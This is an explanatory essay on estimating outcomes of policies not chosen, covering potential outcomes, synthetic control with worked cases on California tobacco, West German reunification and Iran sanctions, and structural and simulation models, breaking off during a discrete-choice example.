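# Estimating the outcome of a policy that was not chosen: synthetic control, structural models and simulation

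## The missing outcome and three ways to estimate it

Counterfactual policy evaluation means estimating what would have happened if a government, firm or hospital had chosen an option it rejected. People use it to judge whether a decision was good and whether an advisor who argued for something else deserves credit. The estimate is difficult to make because only the chosen option produces a result.

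A British decision from the Covid-19 pandemic illustrates the problem. On 21 September 2020 the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel of scientists advising UK ministers, met when new infections may have been doubling every seven days. The shortlist of measures in *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) begins with a "circuit-breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections back to a low level. SAGE advised the government to "consider" such a lockdown immediately, as part of a package, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers accused of 'ignoring own advisers' after rejecting SAGE call*. Ministers did not impose one. They took up only the shortlisted advice to work from home, as BBC News' *Covid* reported, and added a 10pm closing time for pubs and restaurants. Regional tiers followed in October, and a four-week national lockdown began on 5 November. The number of Covid-19 patients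 in UK hospitals later peaked at over 39,000, a third of all beds, according to *Epidemiological model based periodic intervention policies for COVID-19 mitigation*.

All of that happened on the branch that ministers took, and we can only estimate what would have happened on the other. A SAGE document quoted by BBC News said that a break as strict and well observed as the rules of late May could set the epidemic back by about 28 days or more. Five years later, the chair's statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* concluded that a September break could have made the November lockdown shorter and milder, and "might conceivably" have made it unnecessary. These are counterfactual estimates about an untaken branch, meaning an option that the decision maker could have chosen but didn't. Nobody can check them against a real outcome, because ministers did not choose that option.

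The advisor can also be an AI system. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government* announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the country's cabinet from January 2026. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that British law gives people specific rights to contest significant decisions that a machine makes alone, but these rights do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI advice materially influences the result. Hospitals have the same arrangement on a smaller scale. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes a clinical AI that makes a recommendation, which the clinician accepts, modifies or rejects. The patient's outcome arrives later, for instance as a blood pressure reading after 30 days. When the clinician rejects the advice, that reading shows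 the result of the clinician's choice, and there is no reading for the treatment the AI recommended.

### Two potential outcomes, one observation

Y(A) is the outcome if the decision maker takes option A, and Y(B) is the outcome if the decision maker takes option B. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Both are well defined before the choice, but afterward people can observe only the outcome of the chosen option. The effect of taking A instead of B is Y(A) − Y(B). No one can observe both terms for the same unit, whether it is a patient, a school or a country, and Holland (1986) named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

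More data on the same case does not help. Suppose the health service had logged every infection in England, hour by hour, from September to December 2020. The log would measure Y(B), the outcome without a circuit-breaker, very precisely, but it would contain no observations of Y(A), the outcome with one. An analyst has to add assumptions because, as *From controlled to undisciplined data* (2020) states, data alone is not sufficient to predict the counterfactual outcome.

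Holland's example of a light switch shows how an assumption can stand in for the missing outcome. Someone who flicks a switch on and off observes the room at two different moments. They treat these as both outcomes for the same moment by assuming that nothing else changed in between. They would be less sure of this if the bulb had been flickering all evening. The assumption is usually harmless for a light bulb, but it doesn't hold for an epidemic, because what happened in October has changed the population by November.

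The alternative is to look at other units. If some patients get a drug and others do not, the difference between the two group averages can show the drug's average effect, provided that how patients ended up in each group does not distort the comparison. But the average effect in a population can differ from the effect on one member, and the question about ministers in September 2020 concerns one country at one time. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) also explains that if one unit's treatment can affect another's outcome, each of N units has 2^N potential outcomes instead of two. With fourteen European countries that either lock down or do not, each country has 16,384. Analysts normally assume there are no such spillovers, which is a strong assumption for neighbouring countries in an epidemic.

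### What each method borrows

Synthetic control estimates the missing outcome for a treated unit, the country, region or firm that adopted the measure under study, from a donor pool of comparison units that did not. The analyst takes a weighted average of the donor pool, choosing the weights so that the average tracks the treated unit before the measure. The average's later path serves as the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened to the treated unit without the measure. Abadie (2021) notes in *Using Synthetic Controls* that the outcome under the measure is already on record, so estimating the effect amounts to estimating the missing outcome. The analyst must assume that an average that tracked the treated unit before the measure would have kept tracking it afterwards had the measure not been adopted.

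Sweden's decision not to lock down in the spring of 2020 is a well-studied case. More than 2,000 Swedish experts signed open letters that April calling for tougher and partly compulsory measures, but the government did not change course, according to Business Insider's *Skeptical experts in Sweden say its decision to have no lockdown*. In *The lockdown effect*, Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021) built a synthetic Sweden from countries that did lock down, weighted 30% Denmark, 26% the Netherlands, 25% Finland, 15% Norway and 4% Spain. By 1 September, the real Sweden had recorded 83,375 new infections, compared with 20,738 in the synthetic one. By this estimate, a lockdown would have reduced infections by 75% and deaths by 38%.

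Structural models use a theory of behaviour to estimate the missing outcome. *What Have We Learned from Structural Models?* (Blundell, 2017) defines a structural economic model as one that incorporates the structure of decision making. The analyst writes down what people want and what constrains them, estimates the unknown quantities from data, changes the policy inside the model and solves for what people would then do. *The Use of Structural Models in Econometrics* (Low and Meghir, 2017) says the main advantage of these models is that they can go beyond the effects of policies already tried. The method requires the theory to be roughly right and its estimated parameters to stay the same when the policy changes (policy invariance).

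Simulation uses a model of dynamics, a set of rules that update the state of a system from one day to the next. Mishra, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19*, asked what would have happened had each of the three countries adopted the others' policies. *Comparative impact assessment of COVID-19 policy interventions in five South Asian countries* describes the central step of such a swap. Each country has a basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible, and a daily value, Rₜ, which falls as restrictions take effect. From the date of the intervention, the simulated country gets the other country's Rₜ, multiplied by the ratio of its own R₀ to the other country's. If a lockdown took the other country from 3 to 0.9, a country that started at 4 would go to 1.2, and its epidemic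 would keep growing under the same policy. This method assumes that the policy would reduce transmission by the same proportion in both countries. On this point, the SAGE minutes caution against assuming that people will respond as they did before.

Structural models and simulation overlap, because economists often have to simulate a structural model to solve it. Simulation can also cover more alternatives than any donor pool could supply. *Optimal health and economic impact of non-pharmaceutical intervention measures* covers about 50,000 scenarios for the UK, with zero, one or two lockdown breaks of one to four weeks each.

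### Simulators written from theory and simulators learned from data

In all the simulators so far, a person wrote the basic structure. An epidemiologist, for example, assumes that infected people infect susceptible people at some rate, and uses data only to estimate that rate. A learned simulator, also called a world model, is built from records of situations, actions and what happened next. Training adjusts a general-purpose function, typically a neural network, until it predicts the next situation from the current one and the action, so nobody has to know the mechanism. Some simulators combine the two approaches, and Mishra and colleagues describe their model as "semi-mechanistic".

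A model's good fit to observed data is weak evidence that it can predict the outcome of a policy that was not chosen. *Ensemble Learning with Statistical and Structural Models* (Mao and Xu, 2020) illustrates this with artificial data on how much of a good consumers buy at different prices. A quadratic curve, fitted without any theory, matched the data well over the observed range of prices but failed badly outside it. A model built on the true theory of the consumers' choices did well in both places. When Mao and Xu gave the theory-based model a wrong value for how readily consumers substitute one good for another, it fitted the observed range worse than the quadratic but still predicted much better outside it, because even a wrong theory of this kind keeps demand falling as the price rises. They regard counterfactual prediction as a special case of prediction outside the range of the data.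 This is one constructed example, in which the theory was at worst half wrong, so it does not prove that theory-based simulators predict better in general.

Here "policy" has its everyday meaning of a public or organizational measure, such as a lockdown. The literature on learned simulators uses the word differently. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, a policy is a mapping from situations to actions, which is called a "decision rule" here. *AlignUSER* (2026), for example, trains language-model agents to stand in for the human users of recommender systems, and each agent picks its next action using a decision rule. The method samples plausible actions from this rule that the human did not take, and compares where they lead with where the human's action led.

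### Regret, levels and rankings

Regret is the value of the best available option minus the value of the chosen one. With two options, the regret of having chosen B is Y(A) − Y(B) if A was better and zero otherwise. Since Y(A) is not observed, any figure for regret depends on a counterfactual estimate.

Such an estimate has level accuracy if it gets the size of each option's outcome right, and ranking accuracy if it correctly identifies the better option. A model that adds 30 to the true value of every option has poor level accuracy but still ranks the options perfectly. The published estimates for Sweden rank the options the same way but differ on the size and speed of the effect. *The unseen toll* cites earlier studies in which a lockdown would have cut Covid-19 deaths by 34% up to mid-May or by up to 47% up to the end of June, though part of that gap is due to the different cut-off dates.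 The studies also disagree on timing. Born and colleagues found that the lockdown took three to four weeks to make a difference. Latour, Peracchi and Spagnolo (2022), in *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden*, found sizable effects within one week and attributed the longer delay mainly to how little Sweden was testing. The agreement on ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because studies that build their comparison from similar neighbours can share the same error.

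### An advisor's credit, worked through

Suppose a decision maker chose option B, which yielded 100 on a scale where higher is better. A model estimates that option A would have yielded 112. The advisor who recommended A then gets credit for the difference of 12.

Suppose the model's estimate of 112 is unbiased, with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 10. Suppose also that the analyst has a flat prior, meaning that they considered every value of Y(A) equally plausible before seeing the estimate. Their belief about Y(A) is then a normal distribution with mean 112 and standard deviation 10. The observed outcome of 100 is 1.2 standard deviations below that mean, so the probability that A was better is about 0.88.

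Other assumptions about the same 112 give other verdicts:

| Assumption about the model's figure | Best estimate of the advisor's credit | Probability that A was better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bias, flat prior | 12 | 0.88 |
| Overstates A by 6, flat prior | 6 | 0.73 |
| Overstates A by 12, flat prior | 0 | 0.50 |
| Overstates A by 20, flat prior | −8 | 0.21 |
| No bias, but the analyst expected the options to differ by only about 10 either way | 6 | 0.80 |

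Any error in the model's estimate carries over in full to the advisor's estimated credit. Let the estimate be Y(A) + e, where Y(A) is the true outcome under the policy not chosen and e is the error. If Y(B) is the observed outcome, the estimated credit is Y(A) + e − Y(B), which is the true credit plus e. Because the credit is a small difference between two large numbers, an error that is modest relative to the outcome can be enormous relative to the credit. Suppose the model's estimate is 112, while Y(A) and Y(B) are both 100. The estimate is 12% too high, and the advisor's entire credit of 12 is an artefact. If the same estimate were too high by more than 12, the advisor would deserve blame.

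Judging the advisor over many decisions reduces random error but not bias. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average credit over 100 decisions falls from 10 to 1, but a bias of 12 stays at 12, so the estimate looks more accurate than it is. Random error also inflates estimated regret, because regret cannot be negative. If A and B are equally good every time and the model is unbiased with a standard error of 10, the estimated credit averages zero, but the estimated regret averages about 4 even though the true regret is zero.

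One partial remedy is to run both options through the model. If it overstates every outcome by 12, it will put B at 112 as well, and the difference between the two modelled figures will correctly be zero. Ranking accuracy is enough for that comparison, but not for comparing a modelled A with an observed B, as analysts naturally do once they have B's result. The remedy also fails if the model overstates A more than B, which may well happen when it is based on plenty of data about B and hardly any about A.

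The accuracy of an estimate therefore depends on the size of e, which nobody can observe on the untaken branch, so the evidence about it is indirect. Theory can establish when a method's error should vanish and when it cannot, but not whether Britain in 2020 met the conditions. Researchers can measure the error directly by planting an effect in the data or applying a method where nothing happened, though these tests may be easier than real cases. Randomized experiments and later events provide evidence from real behaviour, but only for measures that somebody was able to randomize or eventually adopted. Official inquiries show how much institutions will rely on a modelled branch, but rarely whether the model was right. For learned simulators, the most direct evidence is an audit that compares their predictions with real outcomes held back from training, although it covers only actions that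 somebody took.

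## How a synthetic control is built and when theory says it fails

Before synthetic control, economists used their own judgment to choose which places to compare. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans left the port of Mariel for the United States, and most of them went to Miami. To estimate the effect on wages and jobs there, the economist David Card compared Miami with Atlanta, Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa–St. Petersburg. According to the textbook chapter *Synthetic Control*, Card justified choosing those four cities in a footnote. A different choice of cities might have changed his estimate. Synthetic control replaces much of that judgment with a calculation that others can repeat.

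### The steps

The analyst first chooses a donor pool, which should contain units that resemble the treated unit, did not adopt the measure or anything like it during the study, and had no large upheaval of their own. The analyst then chooses predictors, which are characteristics from before the measure that help forecast the outcome. They nearly always include earlier values of the outcome.

Each donor then gets a weight. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, require every weight to be zero or positive and all the weights to sum to one, so the synthetic control is an ordinary weighted average of real places. Among all such sets of weights, a computer looks for the one that minimizes

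√[ v₁(X₁ − S₁)² + v₂(X₂ − S₂)² + … + vₖ(Xₖ − Sₖ)² ]

Here X₁ is the treated unit's value on the first of k predictors, and S₁ is the weighted average of the donors' values on it. The numbers v₁ to vₖ set how much matching each predictor matters. They form the diagonal of a matrix V, which the textbook calls the "importance matrix". Usually no weighted average of the donors matches every predictor at once, so V determines which mismatches the analyst tolerates.

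Analysts can set V from what they know about the subject. Abadie and colleagues instead chose the V that made the synthetic control track the outcome most closely before the measure. Abadie explains that when the pre-treatment record is long, analysts can also fit the weights on its earlier half and keep the V that best predicts the outcome in the later half.

The weights then stay fixed. In each period after the measure, the estimated effect is the treated unit's outcome minus the weighted average of the donors' outcomes. The fitting uses no outcomes from after the measure, so an analyst can publish the weights before those outcomes exist. This guards against trying specifications until one gives a welcome result.

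### A case worked by hand

Suppose there are two years of data before the measure and one after, and the only predictors are the two earlier outcomes.

| Unit | Year 1 | Year 2 | Weight | Year 3, after the measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treated unit | 10 | 12 | – | 12 |
| Donor 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Donor 2 | 12 | 14 | 0.5 | 17 |
| Donor 3 | 20 | 10 | 0 | any value |

In year 2, donors 1 and 3 are at 10 and donor 2 is at 14, so a weighted average of 12 requires a weight of 0.5 on donor 2. In year 1, donor 2 then contributes 6 of the required 10, and the remaining weight must contribute 4. Putting all of it on donor 1 achieves this, since half of 8 is 4, while any weight on donor 3 would make the total too high. The only weights that fit are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In year 3, the counterfactual is half of 11 plus half of 17, which is 14. The treated unit is at 12, so the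 estimated effect of the measure is −2.

V did not affect this result, because the fit is exact whatever importance V gives each year. Suppose instead that the treated unit started at (10, 16). An exact fit is then impossible, because no weighted average of the donors' year 2 values (10, 14 and 10) can reach 16. If the analyst gives nearly all the importance to year 1, the weights stay half and half and the counterfactual stays at 14. If the two years count equally, donor 2 gets all the weight and the counterfactual becomes 17, so the choice of V changes the estimate by 3.

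The points that weighted averages can reach form the convex hull of the donors, which here is a triangle with the three donors at its corners. The point (10, 12) lies on one edge and (10, 16) lies outside. An analyst who permits negative weights can still match (10, 16) perfectly by extrapolating, with weights of −1/6 on donor 1, 3/2 on donor 2 and −1/3 on donor 3. A chance event that raises donor 2's later outcome by 1 then raises the counterfactual by 1.5, and a rise in donor 3's outcome lowers it.

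Ordinary regression also weights the donor units, but it leaves the weights implicit. Abadie compares the two methods by estimating what income per head in West Germany would have been without reunification in 1990. The synthetic West Germany consists of Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%). The equivalent regression gives non-zero weight to nearly all of the 16 donor countries, and the weights on Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are negative. A reader who knows the Austrian economy can dispute its weight in the synthetic control, but the regression's weight of minus 9% on Greece is much harder to interpret.

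### California's tobacco programme

The study that made the method popular concerns Proposition 99, which California's voters passed in November 1988. It raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking education and media campaigns. Cigarette sales then fell, but the rest of the country was a poor comparison because sales had already been falling faster in California than elsewhere. Sales were also lower in California in 1988, at 90.1 packs per person, compared with an average of 114.2 in the states that Abadie and colleagues considered as donors.

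Abadie and colleagues removed four states that started their own tobacco programmes, seven that raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more, and the District of Columbia, leaving 38 donor states. The predictors were the retail price of cigarettes, income, the share of people aged 15 to 24, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988. Five states received positive weights: Utah 33.4%, Nevada 23.4%, Montana 19.9%, Colorado 16.4% and Connecticut 6.9%.

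Cigarette sales in this synthetic California followed those in the real one closely from 1970 and were 91.6 packs per person in 1988. Its income was about a fifth lower than real California's, because income added little to the prediction of sales once the other predictors were included and so had very little weight in V. This mismatch is harmless if income also had no separate influence on smoking after 1988, but the earlier fit cannot establish that.

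Cigarette sales in California and the synthetic control diverged after 1988. From 1989 to 2000, Californians bought on average almost 20 fewer packs a year than the synthetic control, a reduction of about a quarter, and by 2000 the gap was 26 packs. An earlier regression study had estimated a reduction of about 14 packs by 1997, while Abadie and colleagues estimated 24. They attribute part of the difference to the earlier study's use of the whole of the rest of the country as its comparison group, which included states such as Massachusetts and Florida that had adopted similar programmes.

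### Placebo runs

A gap of 20 packs means little if the method often produces such gaps in states without the policy. To check, Abadie and colleagues pretended that each donor state in turn had passed Proposition 99. They moved California into the donor pool, built a synthetic version of that state, and recorded the gap after 1988.

Some of these placebo runs were uninformative because the synthetic control fitted poorly even before the programme. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales in the donor pool in every year of that period, so no average of other states could reproduce it. Its mean squared prediction error before 1989 was 3,437, while California's was about 3. A state that fitted so badly before the programme would be expected to show a large gap afterwards too. Abadie and colleagues therefore divided each state's mean squared error after the programme by its error before.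 California's ratio was about 130, higher than that of any donor state. The typical gap between California and its synthetic control was under 2 packs before the programme and about 20 afterwards.

California thus ranked first of 39 states, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026. This would be a true probability if the state that got the programme had been chosen at random, which Abadie calls a rather improbable setting. Otherwise it is only a way of expressing California's rank. However large the effect, the p-value can't fall below 0.026 with 38 donors, or below 0.05 with 19. For some events, a placebo is hard to imagine. Abadie gives the example of West Germany's reunification, where using France as a placebo would mean imagining a country for it to reunify with.

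A placebo run also cannot detect an error that affects only the treated unit. If something other than the policy had cut smoking in California alone in 1989, California would still have ranked first.

### Why a long, close fit should carry over

The argument for trusting the synthetic control after the measure rests on a factor model. It supposes that, without the measure, the outcome of unit j in period t is

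Yⱼₜ = δₜ + θₜZⱼ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ

The term δₜ is a trend common to all units. Zⱼ represents observed characteristics, such as income, and θₜ is their effect in period t. μⱼ represents unobserved characteristics, and λₜ is their effect in period t. The term εⱼₜ is random noise. Difference-in-differences, an older method that compares the change in a treated unit with the change in a control group, corresponds to the special case in which λₜ is constant. The factor model allows λₜ to vary, so unobserved characteristics can matter more in some years than in others.

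If the weighted donors had the same Z and the same μ as the treated unit, their later average would be an unbiased estimate of its missing outcome. Nobody can match μ directly, but a long and close fit before the policy is evidence that the unobserved causes balance. If people in California were unusually responsive to news about the dangers of smoking and synthetic California was not, a gap would open between their lines whenever such news became more or less prominent. The lines would stay together only if random noise cancelled the difference year after year, which could happen by luck over three years but is very unlikely over nineteen years with little noise.

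Abadie and colleagues turn this reasoning into a bound on the bias. In its simplest version, which uses only the variance of the noise, the bias is at most

(λ̄²F / ξ) × σ × √(J / T₀)

F is the number of unobserved factors, and λ̄ is the largest value that any of them takes. J is the number of donors, T₀ is the number of periods before the policy, and σ is the size of the noise. The quantity ξ is small when a factor or combination of factors varied little before the policy. Quadrupling the number of pre-treatment periods halves the bound, while quadrupling the number of donors doubles it because a larger pool offers more ways to fit the past by chance.

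The bound is more useful for showing what increases bias than for limiting its size. California had 38 donors and 19 pre-treatment years, so the square root is about 1.4. The first bracket is always at least 1, so this version of the bound allows a bias larger than a typical year's noise. The bound also assumes that the synthetic control exactly reproduces the treated unit's past. Abadie warns against reading it as a guarantee that bias disappears with enough data, because a long record does not make up for a bad fit. The factor model is itself an assumption that nobody can test directly, as the textbook chapter notes.

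### Conditions that the fit cannot check

The policy must not affect the donors. Anti-smoking feeling might have spread from California to other states, or tobacco companies might have moved advertising money from those states into California. Either would have lowered smoking among the donors and made the programme look weaker than it was. Smuggling into California would have made it look stronger, because the data cover only taxed sales. Abadie and colleagues judged that only massive smuggling could have explained the result.

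The same problem arises for West Germany. If reunification drew demand and investment away from Austria, which makes up 42% of the synthetic control, the counterfactual is too low and the estimated loss is too small. Dropping Austria would remove the spillover, but neighbours are often the best donors because the same regional shocks affect them. Readers can at least work out the direction of the error when the weights are published.

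The method also assumes that people don't react to a policy before it starts. If firms cut investment when a government announces a tax, the months before the tax are already affected, and a synthetic control fitted to those months will copy part of the effect. Researchers can avoid this by moving the start date in the analysis back to before the announcement. Choosing too early a date does no harm, because the method estimates each period's effect separately and the unaffected periods will show gaps near zero. When Abadie backdates German reunification by ten years to 1980, the synthetic West Germany still tracks the real one until 1990, and the gap appears around the time of the actual reunification.

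The treated unit should lie inside or close to the donors' convex hull. If it is too rich, large or unusual, it can sometimes be made to fit by converting the outcome to growth rates or to differences from each unit's own average. This assumes that, without the policy, the treated unit would have grown like the donors despite its different level. The assumption fails if poorer countries tend to catch up with richer ones, because growth then depends on the level. Differencing can also add noise. Abadie and colleagues advise against using synthetic control where the fit is poor.

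### How a good fit can mislead

*Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (Spruk, 2026) shows how a unit can fit almost perfectly and still be a bad comparison, although everything above treats a good fit as reassuring.

In a simple example, a treated unit's income depends on a general growth trend and the price of oil: income = trend + 2 × oil price. One donor's income follows the same formula. Another donor has no oil, and its income = 3 × trend. Before the policy, the trend and the oil price both happen to be 1, then 2, then 3. All three places therefore have incomes of 3, 6 and 9, and any weighted average of the two donors fits the treated unit perfectly.

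Then the trend rises to 4 while the oil price falls to 1. Without the policy, the treated unit and its twin would both have an income of 6, while the donor without oil has 12. A synthetic control that weights the two donors equally gives 9, so the analyst reports that the policy reduced income by 3, when it had no effect. The earlier fit could not have given the analyst a reason to weight the twin more heavily.

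Spruk calls the part of the oil price that breaks away from the other factors a silent factor. It is nearly invisible before the measure and active after it. In the bound of Abadie and colleagues this is the case of ξ close to zero, where the bound becomes so large that it limits nothing. Spruk replaces it with a bound for each period separately, which requires neither a perfect fit nor a large ξ:

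bias in period t ≤ leverage in period t × systematic misfit

Systematic misfit is the part of the pre-treatment error that comes from a real difference between the treated unit and its synthetic control, rather than from noise. Leverage measures how far the factors in period t have moved from their earlier pattern. Suppose there is only one factor, and the treated unit is more sensitive to it than the synthetic control by an amount d. The misfit is then d times the factor's typical size before treatment, and the bias in period t is d times the factor's size in that period. Leverage is the bias divided by the misfit, which equals the factor's size in period t divided by its typical size before treatment. If the leverage is 5 and the misfit is 0.02, the bias is 0.10.

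With several factors, leverage is √(gₜ′S₀⁻¹gₜ), where gₜ lists the factors' values in period t and S₀ is the matrix of their average squares and products before the policy. Leverage rises when a factor becomes unusually large or when two factors that used to move together diverge. Before the policy, the average of squared leverage equals the number of factors. Spruk treats leverage as high when its square exceeds three times that number.

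An analyst can estimate leverage from the shock and the donors alone, so this warning is available before anyone looks at the treated unit's later outcomes. But it covers only factors that the analyst can measure or extract from the donors, and it cannot detect a shock that affects only the treated unit.

### Iran after the sanctions of 2012

Spruk applies this to the sanctions on Iran. In January 2012 the European Union adopted an embargo on Iranian crude oil, and in March SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages, disconnected designated Iranian banks. Two years later the world oil price fell by more than half, which makes it hard to tell how much of Iran's later trouble came from the sanctions and how much from the oil price.

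The donor pool is nineteen developing economies that kept normal relations with the United States, the European Union and Israel, faced no comprehensive sanctions and had no coup, revolution or new civil war around 2012. The synthetic Iran is 37% Mexico, 25% Nigeria, 24% Thailand and 13% Kazakhstan. It tracks Iran's income per head from 1996 to 2011 with a typical error of about 1.4%, which is an excellent fit by the usual standard.

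The synthetic Iran depends much less on oil than the real one. Oil rents, the income from oil above the cost of producing it, averaged 22.9% of Iran's GDP before the sanctions and 7.3% of the synthetic Iran's. This difference did not show during the boom of the 2000s, because oil prices and growth in the donor countries rose together. Two factors that Spruk extracted from the donors' growth account for 92% of the variation in the oil price before 2012, but the relationship broke down after 2014.

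Adding oil rents to the list of predictors barely helps. The standard procedure picks the V that gives the best fit before the measure, and because matching Iran's oil dependence does not improve that fit, oil gets practically no importance. An exact match is also impossible. Kazakhstan, the most oil-dependent donor, had oil rents of 16.6%, which is 6.3 percentage points below Iran's, so Iran lies outside the donors' hull on this characteristic. Putting all the weight on Kazakhstan would leave that gap and raise the typical error from about 0.014 to 0.35 in log income.

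Spruk therefore adds two countries with more oil, Azerbaijan and Angola, and adjusts in two ways. The first chooses new weights that match Iran's oil rents exactly, but the fit is worse (0.053). The second keeps the original weights and applies a correction. A regression across the 21 donors, controlling for their earlier growth, estimates how much an extra percentage point of oil rents changed growth after 2011. Over 2018–24, each extra percentage point lowered income by about 0.013 log points. Iran and its synthetic control differ by 15.5 percentage points, so the correction is 0.2 log points, more than twice the uncorrected estimate of the loss from sanctions in those years.

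| Estimated effect on income per head, in log points | 2012–15 | 2016–17 | 2018–24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard synthetic control | −0.127 | −0.087 | −0.089 |
| Reweighted to match oil rents | −0.109 | −0.022 | +0.054 |
| Original weights with oil correction | −0.122 | −0.011 | +0.109 |

A value of −0.127 is a loss of about 12%. A loss of roughly this size in 2012–15 remains after every adjustment. Iran ranks first of 20 countries in the placebo runs for standard synthetic control, the strongest result possible with 20 countries. But the estimate is only moderately robust. Leverage in those years was about 8, so if the whole pre-treatment error of 0.0144 were systematic and in the worst direction, the bias could reach 0.11, nearly the whole effect. Spruk calculates that the conclusion holds as long as no more than about a fifth to two-fifths of the error was systematic in this way.

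The standard method alone gives an estimated loss of about 8% in Iranian incomes from sanctions through 2024, but this loss disappears with any adjustment for oil. The positive figures in the last column are not evidence that Iran gained. The correction comes from a regression with five parameters and 21 countries, and it may be too large if the effect of additional oil dependence shrinks as dependence grows. Iran's oil exports, mostly to China, also recovered, and its official growth figures may be too high. With another measure of oil dependence, the estimate for 2018–24 is close to zero.

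Even a perfect correction for oil would leave a more basic problem. Leverage for 2018–24 is about 27, mostly because the donors' own growth departed from its earlier pattern for reasons other than oil. At that leverage, the same small pre-treatment error allows a bias of up to 0.38, four times the reported loss. Spruk concludes that we cannot determine from these comparison countries whether sanctions did lasting damage.

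### Variants and what they cost

Several newer methods relax different restrictions on the weights. They do better than the original synthetic control when their own assumptions hold, but Iran is a case where those assumptions fail.

Augmented synthetic control can be used when the fit is imperfect. It starts from the usual weights and adds a regression forecast of how much the remaining mismatch in pre-treatment outcomes should affect later outcomes. In the worked example, a treated unit at (10, 16) would get donor 2, at (12, 14), as its synthetic control, plus an adjustment for being 2 lower in the first year and 2 higher in the second. The drawback is that the method extrapolates, because the adjustment amounts to allowing negative weights. It also cannot correct a mismatch that did not affect earlier outcomes. For Iran, it gives an estimate of −0.091 in 2018–24, nearly the same as the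 standard method's.

Synthetic difference-in-differences does not require levels to match, because it allows a constant gap between the treated unit and the weighted donors. It also weights some pre-treatment periods more than others. A treated unit at (110, 112) could then use the half-and-half average from the worked example, which is always 100 lower, and its counterfactual would be 114. This assumes that a unit ten times the size would have grown by the same absolute amount, a comparison the original method would not have allowed. The donor weights are still non-negative and sum to one, so the method is no better than the original at matching an oil dependence that exceeds every donor's. Its estimate for Iran in 2018–24 is −0.121.

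Generalized synthetic control does not use donor weights. It estimates the common factors from the donors and the treated unit's sensitivity to each factor from the years before the measure, then multiplies the two to project the missing outcome. The treated unit therefore no longer has to lie inside the hull. But if two factors moved together before the measure, it is hard to estimate the unit's sensitivity to each one separately, and the variance of the projection grows with the square of the leverage. For Iran, the estimate for 2018–24 changes from a gain of more than 0.2 log points with nineteen donors to a loss of 0.42 when Azerbaijan and Angola are added.

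Spruk also ran these methods on artificial data modelled on Iran, with a true later effect of −0.05 and a treated unit more dependent on oil than any donor. The standard method's average error was −0.159, compared with −0.210 for synthetic difference-in-differences, −0.082 for augmented synthetic control and −0.055 for generalized synthetic control. Spruk's oil correction was almost unbiased, as expected in a simulation that satisfies its assumptions. When oil had no influence on income in the simulation, all the methods were nearly unbiased, and the unnecessary correction roughly doubled the typical error. No method is safest in every case, so the choice depends on which assumption the analyst can defend.

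### Estimating an action that nobody here took

In the California, West Germany and Iran cases, the analyst estimates what would have happened without a measure or event that did occur. When a decision maker rejects an advisor's recommendation, the analyst must instead estimate what would have happened if the recommended action had been taken. This requires donors that took the action, as in the synthetic Sweden built from countries that locked down.

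The same arithmetic can estimate the effect of acting for a unit that did not act. Suppose the unit at (10, 12) in the worked example did not act, and donors 1 and 2 did act after year 2. Their later average of 14 estimates the unit's outcome with the action. Its actual outcome was 12, so by this estimate acting would have added 2.

The assumptions change in the reverse direction because the analyst needs a model of the outcome under the measure, which the usual direction does not require. The donors' responses must represent the response the unit would have had, but the weights come from years in which nobody had acted. Those years show whether the units had similar growth or illness, but they may contain no information about how well each government could enforce a lockdown or how readily its people would comply. In Spruk's terms, such a difference is an extreme silent factor, absent until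 the action begins.

Agarwal, Shah and Shen developed this reversal as "synthetic interventions". Their method estimates each unit's outcome under each of several interventions by weighting the units that received that intervention. It relies on a factor model in which the intervention may change the factors from period to period, but not each unit's hidden characteristics. If that holds, weights that balance those characteristics before the intervention will still balance them afterwards. The assumption is plausible when the traits that shaped a place's past outcomes also determine its response to the intervention, and weak when the response depends on traits that did not affect those outcomes.

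The donors must also have adopted the same policy. A lockdown in one country may have started earlier, lasted longer or closed different businesses than the one an advisor proposed in another, and the average of several lockdowns may not match any that was recommended. Governments that acted may have done so because their situation was already worse. Limiting the donors to more comparable places leaves fewer of them, and if no comparable place has tried the measure, there are no donors.

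## How structural models and simulators compute an untaken branch

Structural models and simulators compute the missing outcome from equations, so they don't require donors, and an analyst can use them to evaluate even a policy that no one has tried. But the analyst has to make stronger assumptions about how people or systems respond.

### From equations to a counterfactual

Writing the equations takes most of the judgement. Attanasio and Blair (2018), in *Structural Modelling in Policymaking*, list what a well-defined model of behaviour should specify: what people want, what constrains them, what they know and believe, how they differ, how they interact, and which of these will stay the same when the environment changes. The people in the model do not have to be rational.

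Discrete-choice models deal with choices among a few options, such as how to get to work. Suppose commuters choose between driving and a ferry with fare p. A commuter's net benefit from the ferry is a − bp + e, where b measures how much a higher fare puts people off, a covers everything else that makes the ferry attractive on average, and e is a personal taste that the analyst cannot see. Commuters take the ferry when their net benefit is above zero. If e follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one, the share who take the ferry is

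1 / (1 + exp(−(a − bp)))

The analyst estimates a and b by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. To evaluate a different fare, the analyst keeps these estimates, sets p to the new fare and recalculates the share.

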